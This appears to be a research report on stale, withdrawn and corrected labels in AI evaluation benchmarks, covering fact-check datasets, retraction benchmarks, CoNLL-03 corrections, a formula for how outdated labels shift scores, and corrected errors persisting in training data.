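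A mistaken fact-check can add further errors to VeriTaS, because about half of its claims are corrected versions that language models wrote using the fact-checkers' articles. If the article is wrong, the "corrected" claim may be false and still be labeled as acceptable. For example, if a model had used PolitiFact's first article to correct the advertisement about Claire McCaskill, the new version might have had her talking about commercial flights.

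| Dataset | Date of verdict | Link to verdict | Date of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | No | No | No |
| FACTors | Yes | Yes | In the paper only |
| Politi-Fact-Only | Yes | Yes | No |
| VeriTaS | Yes | Yes | Approximate, from the release |

Neither FACTors nor Politi-Fact-Only has a field for an earlier verdict or the date someone last checked the link. A user could start recording this information by following the links, but would find only the changes that the fact-checker left visible on the page.

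### A stated time for every label

A label's reference time is the date as of which it is meant to be correct, which is not quite the same as the date of the verdict. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, October 2026) compared a new Japanese benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, with 14 earlier ones. It found that none of the 14 fully met the criterion of tying labels to a recorded reference time. Six met it partly, including VeriTaS and AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims with evidence from the web.

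AVeriTeC and VeriTaS use the claim's date as a cutoff for evidence. A system under test may not use anything published later, because that could include the fact-checker's own article. But the label can still depend on later evidence. PolitiFact's False rating of Clinton's claim, for instance, relied on an FBI announcement made three days after she spoke. A model that followed the cutoff would have had good reason to answer "half true", and would have been marked wrong.

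The comparison is strict, and Niwa and colleagues chose criteria that their own benchmark meets. Under PolitiFact's timing rule, a dated rating comes close to having a reference time, but the rule has exceptions, and other fact-checkers may follow different rules. A builder who combines data from 104 organisations, as Rothermel and colleagues did, can't assume that every date means the same thing.

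JSFactCheckBench has 1,913 claims taken from language models' answers to 85 questions about rumours on Japanese social media. No institution had judged these claims, so three professional annotators checked each one against web pages from approved sources. They labelled it supported, refuted or not decidable, and recorded the page, the deciding passage and a reference time. The reference time is the day the researchers collected the evidence, unless the claim names another time. For instance, the claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money is refuted as of 15 February 2026.

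The prompt for the model under test can begin with the same date and an instruction to judge the statement as of that day, not as of the model's training data. This matters because the answers to 46 percent of the questions can change over time, for example when a company changes its policy.

Niwa and colleagues tested six models with and without the date. The date made a statistically significant difference for three of them in at least one setting, but it didn't always raise scores. When Llama-3.1-Swallow, a small Japanese model, had to pick the relevant page from up to ten, the date raised its score from 0.458 to 0.521 (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect). When it had no pages, the date lowered its score from 0.444 to 0.418. Including the date does not reliably improve a model's answers, but it makes the question fair, because an answer for the wrong year can't then be blamed on a missing date.

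A reference time also doesn't keep the labels current. Niwa and colleagues write that continued use of the benchmark "will require periodic updates to both evidence and labels". Some labels will be hard to update because they have no linked source. If a claim was that an agency had not announced something, and the annotators found no announcement in the approved pages, they labelled the claim as supported without citing a page. The agency could make the announcement the next day, and a program that rechecked the benchmark's links would miss it.

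### What "not retracted" means

Dates matter even more when a label records that something has not happened. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025) introduces PubMed Retraction, a benchmark of 12,192 biomedical articles published between 2000 and 2025, to test whether a model can predict retractions. Each record has a PubMed identifier, title, abstract, authors, affiliations, journal and a yes-or-no field for retraction. The label is yes if PubMed, the US government's database of biomedical literature, lists the article as retracted. The records have no fields for the dates of publication, retraction or the search.

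About 9,100 of the articles have the label "no", which means only that PubMed did not list them as retracted when Chen and colleagues looked. By then, an article from 2000 had been open to criticism for about 25 years, while there had hardly been time for anyone to report a problem with one from 2025. A "no" is therefore much better evidence that the older article is sound.

At the 0.12 percent rate for papers from 2021, journals would retract only about 11 of the 9,100, too few to affect most scores. But Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.5 to 2 percent of papers from 2022 closely resemble the products of paper mills. If the same were true of these articles, 140 to 180 of them would be suspect. Some of a retraction detector's apparent false alarms may therefore be correct early detections. The detector would lose a point for each one, and might regain it years later if the journal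 retracted the article.

The missing dates could also make the task easier than it should be. Chen and colleagues added measures of reputation to each record, such as the author's h-index, a score based on how many well-cited papers they have written. The h-index came from the database Semantic Scholar, where it presumably keeps rising after the paper appears. For a paper from 2005, the model may be using twenty years of later citations, which no journal editor would have had when the manuscript arrived. Mass retractions can leave a similar trace if they lead a database to drop the journal. With the added information, the system's average F1 score (which penalises both missed retractions and false alarms) rose from 66.5 to 76.2 percent, though some of this gain may come from hindsight.

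A better label would be "not retracted as of 1 December 2025", with the publication date. A builder could also test only on papers at least five years old, although 18 percent of retractions in rheumatology took longer than that.

### Records that institutions provide

Fact-checkers, journals and legal publishers all produce records that a program can read. The records differ greatly in how well they preserve old verdicts.

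ClaimReview is a short piece of code that fact-checkers add to their articles so that search engines can recognise the claim and the rating. Fact-checkers have used it since 2015, according to Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust*. Google displayed the rating in its search results, which gave fact-checkers a reason to add the code. In June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it was retiring this display and several others, and in September it removed ClaimReview from the tool that shows website owners how their pages perform in search. Poynter (2025) reported that the decision puzzled fact-checkers.

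The ClaimReview code is still in use. Rothermel and colleagues obtained records up to 31 March 2026 through Google's API and Data Commons, a public data collection. However, the number of new records has fallen since the first quarter of 2025. Google's decision is probably not the only cause, because the decline seems to have begun slightly before the announcement. Rothermel and colleagues warn that the end of ClaimReview could make it harder to collect new claims for VeriTaS.

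One dataset contains about 398,000 ClaimReview records. A typical record has the claim, the rating, the date and the address of the article, but not the reasons for the rating. Only 13.3 percent link to the place where the claim appeared. About 1,200 date the claim later than the fact-check, which is impossible. In 2022 Google stopped recommending the publication date field because its search display did not use it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removes datePublished Property From Fact Check Structured Data* (2022).

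These records describe only the current rating, which is their main weakness where stale labels are concerned. When a fact-checker re-rates a claim and edits the code, the old rating disappears unless someone has saved a copy. If the fact-checker edits the article but forgets the code, a program will collect the old rating from a corrected page. Altuncu and colleagues preferred the code to the visible text wherever both were available, so FACTors could contain such errors.

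Each entry in Crossref's retraction data has the identifiers and dates of both the original paper and the notice, the stated reasons, and the type of notice. The notice can be a retraction, a correction, a reinstatement or an expression of concern (a journal's warning that a paper may be unreliable). With both dates, a builder can work out which papers in a dataset had been retracted on any given day, including the day of copying. That would be enough to repair most of the labels in PubMed Retraction. But the data covers only notices that Retraction Watch's staff have found and entered.

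Lawyers use citators, commercial services that track how later courts have treated a decision. Demir and Canbaz describe the three main American ones, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. Editors at these services read new rulings, label each citation of an older case with a phrase such as "distinguished by" or "overruled", and add coloured warning flags. A citator can therefore show when a precedent was narrowed, unlike the official list of overruled decisions. But a flag applies to a whole case, while a benchmark question usually concerns one point of law. A decision that courts have rejected on one point may still be good law on another.

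Demir and Canbaz cite two studies, from 2000 and 2018, which found that citators missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments. Different citators often describe the same citation differently. They are also commercial, which limits access. Demir and Canbaz looked for the text of 329 citing cases in CourtListener, a free public archive, and found 239.

They also tested whether language models could do the editors' work. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate model on their broader categories, recognised 21 of the 30 citations that treated a precedent as invalid. Missing nine of 30 would be unacceptable in a service lawyers rely on, but the model could still help a dataset builder decide which rulings to read first. Current models would probably do better than this 2025 model.

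### What happened when researchers corrected a test set

Researchers have repeatedly corrected CoNLL-03, one of the best-known tests in language processing. Systems must find names in 1996 news reports and classify them as people, organisations, locations or miscellaneous. The labels came from annotators rather than an institution's verdicts, so this case is evidence about the effects of corrections in general.

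Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, changed 457 labels in the English test set and repaired many badly divided words and sentences. They then scored three leading models on both versions, without retraining them:

| Model | F1 on the original | F1 on CoNLL# | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUKE | 94.44 | 97.10 | 2.66 |
| ASP-T0-3B | 93.88 | 96.50 | 2.62 |
| XLM-R FLERT | 93.64 | 95.98 | 2.34 |

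The order of the models stayed the same, but their error rates fell sharply. LUKE's distance from a perfect score shrank from 5.56 points to 2.90, so nearly half of its apparent errors came from the test. Wrong labels caused much of the plateau in scores on the original version, which some researchers had suggested was a natural ceiling for the task.

The way researchers find wrong labels can inflate such gains. Rueda and colleagues began their corrections after noticing that some apparent model errors were mistakes in the answer key. Checking only the labels that models disagree with will find mistakes that lowered the models' scores, but miss those that raised them by counting a wrong answer as correct. Rueda and colleagues reduced this risk by also comparing three earlier corrected versions and by fixing whole classes of errors. However, all three models scored slightly worse after the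 corrections on economic reports that mixed text with tables of figures.

The earlier corrections split the test into rival versions. CoNLL++ changed 309 labels and ReCoNLL changed 105, and the two disagreed on 276. Rueda and colleagues sided with CoNLL++ in 69 percent of these cases and with ReCoNLL in 27 percent, and thought both were wrong in the rest. A third version, CoNLL-CODAIT, differed from the original on 565 labels, partly because its creators had changed the rules. When "Japan" means the national football team, it is a location under the original guidelines but an organisation under the new rules. The new rule is reasonable, but applying it is different from fixing an error, and a single corrected file does not show which labels changed for which reason.

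CoNLL++ became the most widely adopted corrected test set, but Rueda and colleagues wrote that, as of 2024, the "overwhelming majority" of new models were still trained on the original data. Researchers have good reasons not to switch. A model trained on data labeled under one set of rules loses points on a test that follows another, and researchers who switch can no longer compare their results with the published scores of older models. It was also unclear which version to switch to, because another one, CleanCoNLL, appeared at about the same time as CoNLL#.

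### Freezing or revising

The main argument for freezing labels is that scores stay comparable. Suppose a reader finds a score of 94.4 for LUKE in one paper and 96.5 for ASP-T0-3B in another, and does not notice that the second paper used CoNLL#. ASP-T0-3B will seem clearly better, although LUKE beats it on both versions of the dataset. Freezing also lets researchers reproduce a published result. After a revision, someone would have to run the old models again, which may be impossible if a company has retired them.

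Many old verdicts are also still right for their date. Changing the label on Ted Cruz's 2018 claim about Beto O'Rourke because of what O'Rourke said in 2019 would introduce an error. But this argument works only if the model receives the date, so it doesn't justify the outdated labels in LIAR.

The argument for revising is clearest when the institution admits a mistake. A benchmark that kept PolitiFact Oregon's first rating of Rob Cornilles's endorsements would reward models for repeating the error. Revision is also more urgent when people will act on the answers. A medical benchmark that still treated strict blood-sugar control in intensive care as the best practice would give its highest scores to models that gave dangerous advice. Being able to compare those scores with scores from 2005 would not matter to anyone choosing a model for a hospital.

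Revision costs money, but rechecking a published verdict is much simpler than checking a claim from scratch. Annotating JSFactCheckBench cost about $7.50 per claim, or $14,632 in total, because three people had to do that full check for each claim. If rechecking took three minutes per claim, the average for a single annotation in JSFactCheckBench, one person could recheck all 1,283 test statements in LIAR in about 64 hours. That person would first have to find the articles, since LIAR has no links.

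A builder can keep a frozen dataset for comparing models over time and a revised one for testing whether a model is reliable now by leaving each published file unchanged and issuing corrections as a new, numbered release. The change log should give the old label, the new label, the date and the reason for every revised item. It should also distinguish corrected mistakes from changes made because of new labeling rules, which the various versions of CoNLL-03 did not do clearly.

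VeriTaS documents its history, although it records additions to the dataset and not revisions of old labels. It groups claims into dated quarterly sets, and Rothermel and colleagues list the exact versions of the language models that helped produce the labels. They replaced two of Google's models with newer ones for the first quarter of 2026, so if scores on that quarter look unusual, a researcher can check whether the new models are responsible. They had also rebuilt part of an earlier quarter with a different family of models and found that the verdicts were highly consistent, so the replacement probably had little effect on the labels.

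### A record for a withdrawn rating

Withdrawn ratings are the hardest to record. The example below uses PolitiFact's rating of Li-Meng Yan's claim about the coronavirus. The rating's history is real, but the version numbers and the dates of copying and checking are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The coronavirus is a man-made virus created in a laboratory |
| Speaker and date | Li-Meng Yan, 15 September 2020 |
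| Source | PolitiFact, with the article's address and a saved copy |
| Original verdict | Pants on Fire, 16 September 2020 |
| Reference time | 16 September 2020 |
| Copied on | 1 March 2021 |
| Current status | Withdrawn on 17 May 2021, no new rating |
| Stated reason | Scientific dispute, review pending |
| Last checked | 1 December 2026 |
| Label in version 1.0 | Pants on Fire |
| Label in version 1.1 | None |
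| Counts toward the score | In version 1.0 only |

The verdict and the label have separate fields because the institution controls the verdict and the builder controls the label. PolitiFact withdrew its verdict, and the builder then decided to stop scoring the item. Another builder might reasonably keep scoring it and accept "unresolved" as the right answer.

The saved copy is necessary because the last line of the live page still gives the withdrawn rating, which is misleading. The date of the last check shows how long the status has gone unchecked. Without it, users couldn't distinguish a rating that is still withdrawn from one that nobody has looked at since 2021.

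The reference time justifies keeping the old label for Cruz's claim, but not for Yan's. PolitiFact no longer stands by its rating of Yan's claim for any date, so a builder who keeps that label has to defend it without relying on PolitiFact's authority.

When a release revises or removes items, researchers can report the score with and without them. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and the builder discovers that fact-checkers have re-rated 10 and withdrawn 5. A model gets 850 of the 985 unchanged items right. On the re-rated items its answers match 8 of the old labels and 2 of the new ones, and on the withdrawn items they match 4 of the old labels. It then has three scores:

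- Version 1.0, with all the old labels: (850 + 8 + 4) / 1,000 = 86.2 percent
- Version 1.1, with the new labels and without the withdrawn items: (850 + 2) / 995 = 85.6 percent
- Unchanged items only: 850 / 985 = 86.3 percent

The differences are small, but this model matched the outdated verdict in 12 of the 15 changed items, which suggests that it learned the old ratings and not the changes. The totals don't show this pattern, and a researcher can see it only if the old labels are still in the file.

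## How stale labels change a benchmark score

When a label is stale, a model gains undeserved points for giving the old verdict and loses points for giving the current one. How much this changes its score depends on how many labels are stale and which verdict the model tends to give.

### The formula

Suppose a share s of a benchmark's items have stale labels. On the other items the model's accuracy is a. On the stale items it gives the old answer, the one in the answer key, with frequency p_old, and the answer that matches the current verdict with frequency p_new. It can also give some third answer, so p_old and p_new add up to at most 1. The benchmark reports

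measured score = (1 − s)·a + s·p_old

If someone updated the answer key and scored the same answers again, the result would be

current score = (1 − s)·a + s·p_new

The first term is the same in both, so the difference is

current score − measured score = s·(p_new − p_old)

Stale labels can change a model's score by at most the share of labels that are stale. If 1 percent of the labels are stale, the score is wrong by at most one percentage point. If a model gives the old and the current answer equally often on the items with stale labels, its score is correct however many labels are stale.

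To compare models A and B, subtract one score from the other:

measured lead of A = (1 − s)·(a_A − a_B) + s·(p_old,A − p_old,B)

A's lead against current verdicts has the same form, with p_new in place of p_old. The models swap rank when one lead is positive and the other negative. Suppose B is better on the sound items by a margin d, and A gives the old answer more often than B. Then A still comes out ahead on the old answer key if

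s / (1 − s) > d / (p_old,A − p_old,B)

### Two models that swap places

Model A answers 80 percent of the sound items correctly. On the stale items, it gives the old answer 80 percent of the time and the current one 10 percent of the time. Model B answers 82 percent of the sound items correctly, and on the stale items it gives the old answer 10 percent of the time and the current one 80 percent of the time.

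| Share of stale labels | Scored against | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Old labels | 80.0 percent | 78.4 percent |
| 5 percent | Current verdicts | 76.5 percent | 81.9 percent |
| 0.2 percent | Old labels | 80.0 percent | 81.9 percent |
| 0.2 percent | Current verdicts | 79.9 percent | 82.0 percent |

On a benchmark of 1,000 items with 5 percent stale labels, model B answers 19 more of the 950 sound items correctly than model A. But A matches 40 of the 50 stale labels and B only 5, so A finishes 16 items ahead. With the stale labels corrected, B would lead by more than five percentage points.

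With 0.2 percent stale labels, two of the 1,000 items are affected. B leads under either key, and each model's score is wrong by 0.14 points. That error is too small to notice, because a score of 80 percent on 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.3 points from chance alone. The models in this example swap places only if at least 2.8 percent of the labels are stale. Published re-ratings by European fact-checkers and retractions of recent papers are rarer than that, at roughly 0.2 percent or less, but the rate for systematic reviews and undated claims can easily be higher than 2.8 percent.

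The example is also extreme in how differently the two models treat stale items. Real models differ less.

### Why random mistakes do less harm

When an annotator clicks the wrong button, the mistake is unrelated to what any model knows. If a random share e of the labels in a yes-or-no test is wrong in this way, a model with true accuracy a scores (1 − e)·a + e·(1 − a), which equals e + (1 − 2e)·a. If e is 5 percent, true accuracies of 80 and 82 percent become scores of 77.0 and 78.8 percent. Both scores are too low, but apart from chance variation, the models stay in the right order.

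*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) shows that the score on noisy labels tracks the true score when the label error rate is the same for every item. When the rate varies, the noisy score also depends on the covariance between the model's correctness and the label error rate across items.

Every model is scored against the same wrong labels, which helps when comparing models. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark about how a program's running time and memory use grow, includes a simulation in which 15 percent of the labels were corrupted. Treating the errors as separate for each model overstated the uncertainty about the difference between two models' scores by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0. So a two-point lead can still be meaningful when 5 percent of the labels are wrong.

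Stale labels don't have this protection, because they all err towards the old verdict. Training data that ends before a verdict changes normally contains only the old answer, while later data may also contain the new one. Models trained before and after the change therefore differ systematically in p_old and p_new, and adding more items of the same kind won't average the difference away. Stale labels tend to penalize the newer model, which is a problem because people often run benchmarks to find out whether a new model is better than an old one.

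### Five ageing benchmarks

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how stale labels change scores on five popular tests of factual knowledge. One of them, SelfAware, was released in 2023 and still gives China as the most populous country, so a model that answers India loses the point.

The researchers first had a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, pick out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a factual answer that can change. On 18 and 19 July 2025 a program then searched Wikipedia and the wider web for the current answers. Eight models released between July 2023 and September 2024 answered the questions, and a language model judged which answers stated the same fact. Jiang and colleagues calculated three measures, all as shares of the time-sensitive questions:

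- The Dataset Drift Score is the share on which the stored label differs from the answer found on the web.
- The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share on which a model gives the web's answer and the stored label marks it wrong.
- The Temporal Alignment Gap is the share of a model's answers that match the web minus the share that match the stored labels. It is positive if the model is more up to date than the benchmark.

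| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated labels among these | Outdated labels among all questions | Current answers marked wrong, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2 percent | 37.1 percent | 0.8 percent | 9 to 20 percent |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8 percent | 63.8 percent | 8.8 percent | 8 to 17 percent |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2 percent | 24.2 percent | 2.5 percent | 10 to 24 percent |
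| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6 percent | 36.9 percent | 7.2 percent | 8 to 23 percent |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2 percent | 28.3 percent | 3.2 percent | 11 to 22 percent |

The fifth column, the product of the two before it, is an estimate of s.

The figure of 63.8 percent for outdated labels in BoolQ is almost certainly too high. If a label is outdated, no answer can match both the label and the web. GPT-4o-mini matched the web on 77.8 percent of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions and the labels on 73.3 percent, so it must have matched both on at least 51 percent. At most 49 percent of the labels could therefore be outdated. Without BoolQ, the range is 24 to 37 percent.

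The Evaluation Misleading Rate also makes the net effect look larger than it is, because it counts the points a model loses unfairly but not the ones it gains unfairly. On TriviaQA's time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o-mini lost a point for a current answer 19.9 percent of the time and gained a point for an outdated answer 12.4 percent of the time, so its Temporal Alignment Gap was only 7.6 points.

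The change in the whole benchmark's score is that gap multiplied by the share of time-sensitive questions, or s·(p_new − p_old). For TriviaQA, it is at most 0.2 points for any of the eight models. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o-mini would gain 3.1 points and Llama-3-8B would lose 1.5, which is enough to reorder a leaderboard. On TruthfulQA's time-sensitive questions alone, Qwen2.5-14B beat GPT-4o-mini 40.0 to 35.6 percent when scored against the stored labels, but lost 40.6 to 51.3 percent when scored against the current answers.

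The published figures also allow an estimate of p_old and p_new. On TriviaQA's outdated questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer about 54 percent of the time and the old one 33 percent. Llama-3.1-8B gave the current answer 33 percent of the time and the old one 43 percent. The difference in p_old is in the expected direction, but it is 0.10 rather than the 0.7 of the worked example. With 5 percent stale labels, a difference that size could hide a lead of at most about half a point on the sound items.

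About 70 percent of the Temporal Alignment Gaps were positive. The main exception came from BoolQ, whose questions come with a passage to read. GPT-4o-mini's gap was plus 4.4 points without the passages and minus 14.9 with them, and all eight models had negative gaps when they could read the passages. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as old text leading the models to rely on outdated facts. But BoolQ tests reading comprehension, so models are supposed to answer from the passage, and many of these labels are arguably still right.

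The study's drift scores may be too high, because a wrong search result can make a sound label look outdated. In a check of 105 search results, about 90 percent were accurate. In the worst case, the errors would explain ten points of each drift score, leaving about 14 percent outdated labels in Natural Questions. The program that picked time-sensitive questions caught all of them in a test, but roughly one in six of its picks was wrong. The researchers did not look for outdated labels among the questions it rejected, which make up 80 to 98 percent of each benchmark.

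Seven of the eight models are small and open, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and all are at least two years old. Current models probably know more of the recent answers, so old labels would penalise them more often.

Most of the outdated labels also reflect changed facts, not revised verdicts. China was the most populous country when people wrote the question, and no institution had to retract anything. News of such a change spreads widely, but when a fact-checker withdraws a rating, very few of the texts that models learn from may mention it. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025), which found outdated answers in six question-answering datasets, recommends filtering out questions whose answers can change. That is sensible for population figures, but it would not help a dataset of fact-checks, because PolitiFact can revise any rating.

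### Medical reviews that changed their conclusions

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, turned 16,501 abstracts of Cochrane medical reviews into questions labelled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Reviewers had revisited 1,535 of the questions at least once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but a 2019 update concluded that they may.

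The 512 are about 3.7 percent of the distinct questions in the collection. That is a rough value of s for a dataset that kept superseded conclusions as labels, though it leaves out reviews that should have changed but nobody updated.

Vladika and colleagues had eight models answer the 512 questions without reference material, then scored the same answers against both the outdated and the latest labels. GPT-4o had a higher F1 score with the outdated labels (34.1) than with the latest ones (31.1). Llama 3.3 rose from 26.7 with the outdated labels to 34.1 with the latest, which moved it from last place to second. But with three possible labels, scores in the low thirties are close to what guessing would produce, so some of the change in ranking must be luck.

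The differences between the two scores ranged from minus 4.8 to plus 7.4 points. A 7.4-point difference on 3.7 percent of a benchmark's items would change the total score by only about 0.3 points. The models gave the outdated answer 32 to 41 percent of the time, but random guessing would produce much of that rate.

Newer models may repeat outdated medical information less often. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) reports that outdated content persisted in 10.7 percent of cases where the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, and in 3.0 percent of cases where the revision only added something. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Vladika and colleagues, because the two studies used different tasks. The difference between the 2026 paper's two rates suggests that p_old depends on the kind of revision.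 A small change in wording is probably easier to miss than new advice.

### Scores before and after corrections

Other researchers have corrected ordinary labelling mistakes and rescored models. The same formula applies to these corrections, with the mistaken label as the old answer, even though no institution changed its verdict.

In the best-known early study, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average in ten widely used test sets, including about 6 percent in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Correcting ImageNet barely changed the overall ranking of 34 models. On the mislabelled images alone, however, NASNet fell from first to 29th when the models were scored against the corrected labels instead of the original ones, and ResNet-18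 rose from last to first.

That reversal is partly arithmetic, since a model that often repeats the wrong label has fewer chances to give the right one. Northcutt and colleagues also calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the whole test, scored with corrected labels, if the share of originally mislabelled images rose from 2.9 to about 9 percent.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger shift. The task is to choose which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence, such as whether "fields" means enclosed farmland or open plains. The researchers kept each system's answers fixed and scored 4,861 items against three successive answer keys: the original, a correction published in 2022, and their own, which three lexicographers had reviewed.

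| System | Original key | 2022 key | 2026 key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 percent | 91.8 percent | 95.6 percent |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 percent | 91.9 percent | 95.2 percent |
| ConSeC | 81.8 percent | 84.2 percent | 84.9 percent |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 percent | 86.1 percent | 85.2 percent |

SANDWiCH, a specialised system, leads on the original key but trails GPT-5.5 by ten points on the newest, a real case of the rank swap in the worked example. This is probably because specialised systems learn from older collections whose labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the test. ConSeC's score on the 2022 key rose by more than five points when Philippov and colleagues retrained it on a collection that GPT-5.5 had relabelled.

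The last correction changed 211 labels, or 4.3 percent. GPT-5.5 gained credit on 190 of these items and lost it on 5, so p_new was about 0.90 and p_old about 0.02. The formula gives 0.043 × 0.88, or 3.8 percentage points, which matches the observed gain. ConSeC gained credit on 113 items and lost it on 79, for a net gain of 0.7 percentage points.

A group of models built around GPT-5.5 selected the labels that the lexicographers reviewed. As with the corrections to CoNLL-03, checking only labels that differ from some models' answers can favour those models. Claude Fable 5 came out after that selection and still gained 3.3 points from the last correction, so this bias can't be the whole explanation.

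In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 tests of whether a document supports a statement. They found 6.7 percent mislabelled and 9.1 percent ambiguous. After they corrected the mislabelled items and removed the ambiguous ones, MiniCheck, a small specialised model, fell from second to fifth place among nine models. However, people had inspected only the items on which at least one of four large models disagreed with the label.

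Rankings held up better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) revised 1,143 of them and left another 689 unresolved. On the full set, seven models gained 8 to 12 points and kept their order, except that the revision broke one tie. On the items with a revised question or answer, they gained 30 to 40 points, and GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. Some revisions changed the wording of questions, so the revised set was partly a new test.

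*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that correcting PHYBench, a set of physics problems, raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 26.5 to 90.2 percent and moved it from last to first among three models. Most of the faults were in the grading program, which rejected correct formulas written in a different form. However, the experts reviewed only problems that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and removed the flawed ones. Removing problems that a model always fails raises its score automatically, so the new ranking is weak evidence that GPT-5.6-Sol is the best of the three.

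*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that repairs to a test of office tasks raised GPT-4's score from 49 to 57 percent. Scores from before and after the repairs are therefore not directly comparable.

Sometimes there is no agreed correction, only competing sources of labels. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) found that, on one of its two collections, the choice of source often changed which model appeared best. For effusion, the finding on which the sources agreed most, the rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.96). A benchmark builder choosing between PolitiFact and Snopes could similarly expect the choice to affect model rankings mainly on claims where the two disagree.

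### Accepting both answers, and keeping only hard questions

A builder who is unsure about a changed verdict might accept both the old and the current answer. The score is then (1 − s)·a + s·(p_old + p_new), which is never lower than the score under either key. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) shows how much this can inflate a score. It tested models on part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures chosen because a strong model had failed on them. Adding the correct labels but still accepting the wrong ones raised the best model's score by 8.0 points. Accepting only the correct labels raised it by 1.0 point, on a slightly smaller set of images. The models' ranking changed little with either method.

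Benchmark builders often make a benchmark harder by keeping only the items that existing models get wrong. Guo's main result is that this selects for mislabeled items, since a model can be marked wrong because the label is incorrect. In ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images, 11.1 percent of all images were mislabeled, compared with 61 percent of the images that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong.

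Stale labels should accumulate in the same way. Suppose a builder keeps only the items that model B from the worked example gets wrong on the old answer key. B fails 18 percent of the sound items but 90 percent of the stale ones, because it usually gives the current answer. This filtering would raise the share of stale labels from 0.2 percent to 1 percent, or from 5 percent to 21 percent.

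## What models learn from withdrawn and superseded verdicts

How much stale labels distort a score depends on how often a model gives the old answer. A model may give that answer because its training text contained only the old verdict, because it did not learn to connect the new verdict with the question, or because it guessed. Stale labels can cause the error only if developers trained the model on them. Researchers have good evidence that training data contain old verdicts, weaker evidence that models repeat them, and almost none that stale labels are the cause.

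### Corrected errors in training data

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched public training datasets for texts that an official body had later corrected. Journals retract papers, and the European Union publishes corrigenda, notices that state how a passage of law should read. The RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical standards, keeps a list of verified errors in them. The original text usually stays online in each case, so a program that collects text can copy the error without the correction.

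peS2o is a collection of scientific papers for training language models. Gracia searched it for the titles of 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022 and found about 12,200, or roughly one in three. In health and biology the share was 48 percent. For 115 of 145 confirmed matches (79 percent), nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

Many of these papers may still have sound findings. Only 27 percent of the retraction notices for the matched papers cited errors or unreliable results, and 7 percent cited fabricated or falsified data. Gracia's first check of the title matching failed, with 25 of 30 matches correct. Gracia then checked 150 new cases using the same matching rule, found 145 correct, and lowered the count accordingly.

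EurlexResources is a collection of EU laws for training legal models. It holds the laws as first published, and Gracia found no corrigenda among the 337,204 documents checked. Of the 2,082 corrections that the search could test, 1,989 (95.5 percent) were missing, and the erroneous passages were still in place. The 95.5 percent figure depends on a search rule that Gracia changed after the first version failed its check and Gracia had read the failures. The new version passed on a fresh sample.

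In a random sample of 100 uncorrected errors, 46 affected the meaning of the law, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a provision. The French version of one directive, for example, set the minimum time for keeping certain records at one year instead of two. Scope is the most debatable of these categories, and excluding it reduces the count to 20.

On the open web the errors were much rarer, or at least harder to find. In FineWeb-2, a huge collection of web pages, Gracia confirmed copies of 124 of 1,764 corrected errors in EU law, almost all on sites that the EU does not run. This is a minimum, because an attempt to estimate the true rate failed its check twice. For internet standards, Gracia found 60 of 2,321 verified errors in a sample of FineWeb, a similar collection. The sample contained the corrected text for only two of those 60. However, a stricter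 rule for dating the corrections reduced the number of errors found from 60 to two.

New texts also keep repeating retracted findings. Of 397 retracted papers in a citation database, 212 were cited a year or more after retraction. Most papers had few of these 2,210 late citations, but one had 637. Removing every retracted paper from a dataset would still leave the papers that cite them.

### What models answer about the corrected passages

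Gracia had the AI model Claude write 59 questions whose answers differ between the published and the corrected text, and put them to five other models without giving them any documents. The models gave neither version in 167 of the 295 answers, and in one answer a model said it did not know. The other 127 answers gave one of the two versions, and 57 of them (45 percent) matched the error. On a question about testing plastics that touch food, all five models described a test as optional, as the published text does, but the corrected text makes it mandatory.

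A model that picked one of the two versions at random would give the erroneous one half the time, so 45 percent is weak evidence that the models had learned the errors. The 95 percent interval is also wide, from 31 to 60 percent. The rate was 53 percent for corrections to a law's scope and 32 percent for the others. Gracia did not include questions about passages that nobody had corrected, so it is unclear whether the models did worse on the corrected passages than on EU law in general.

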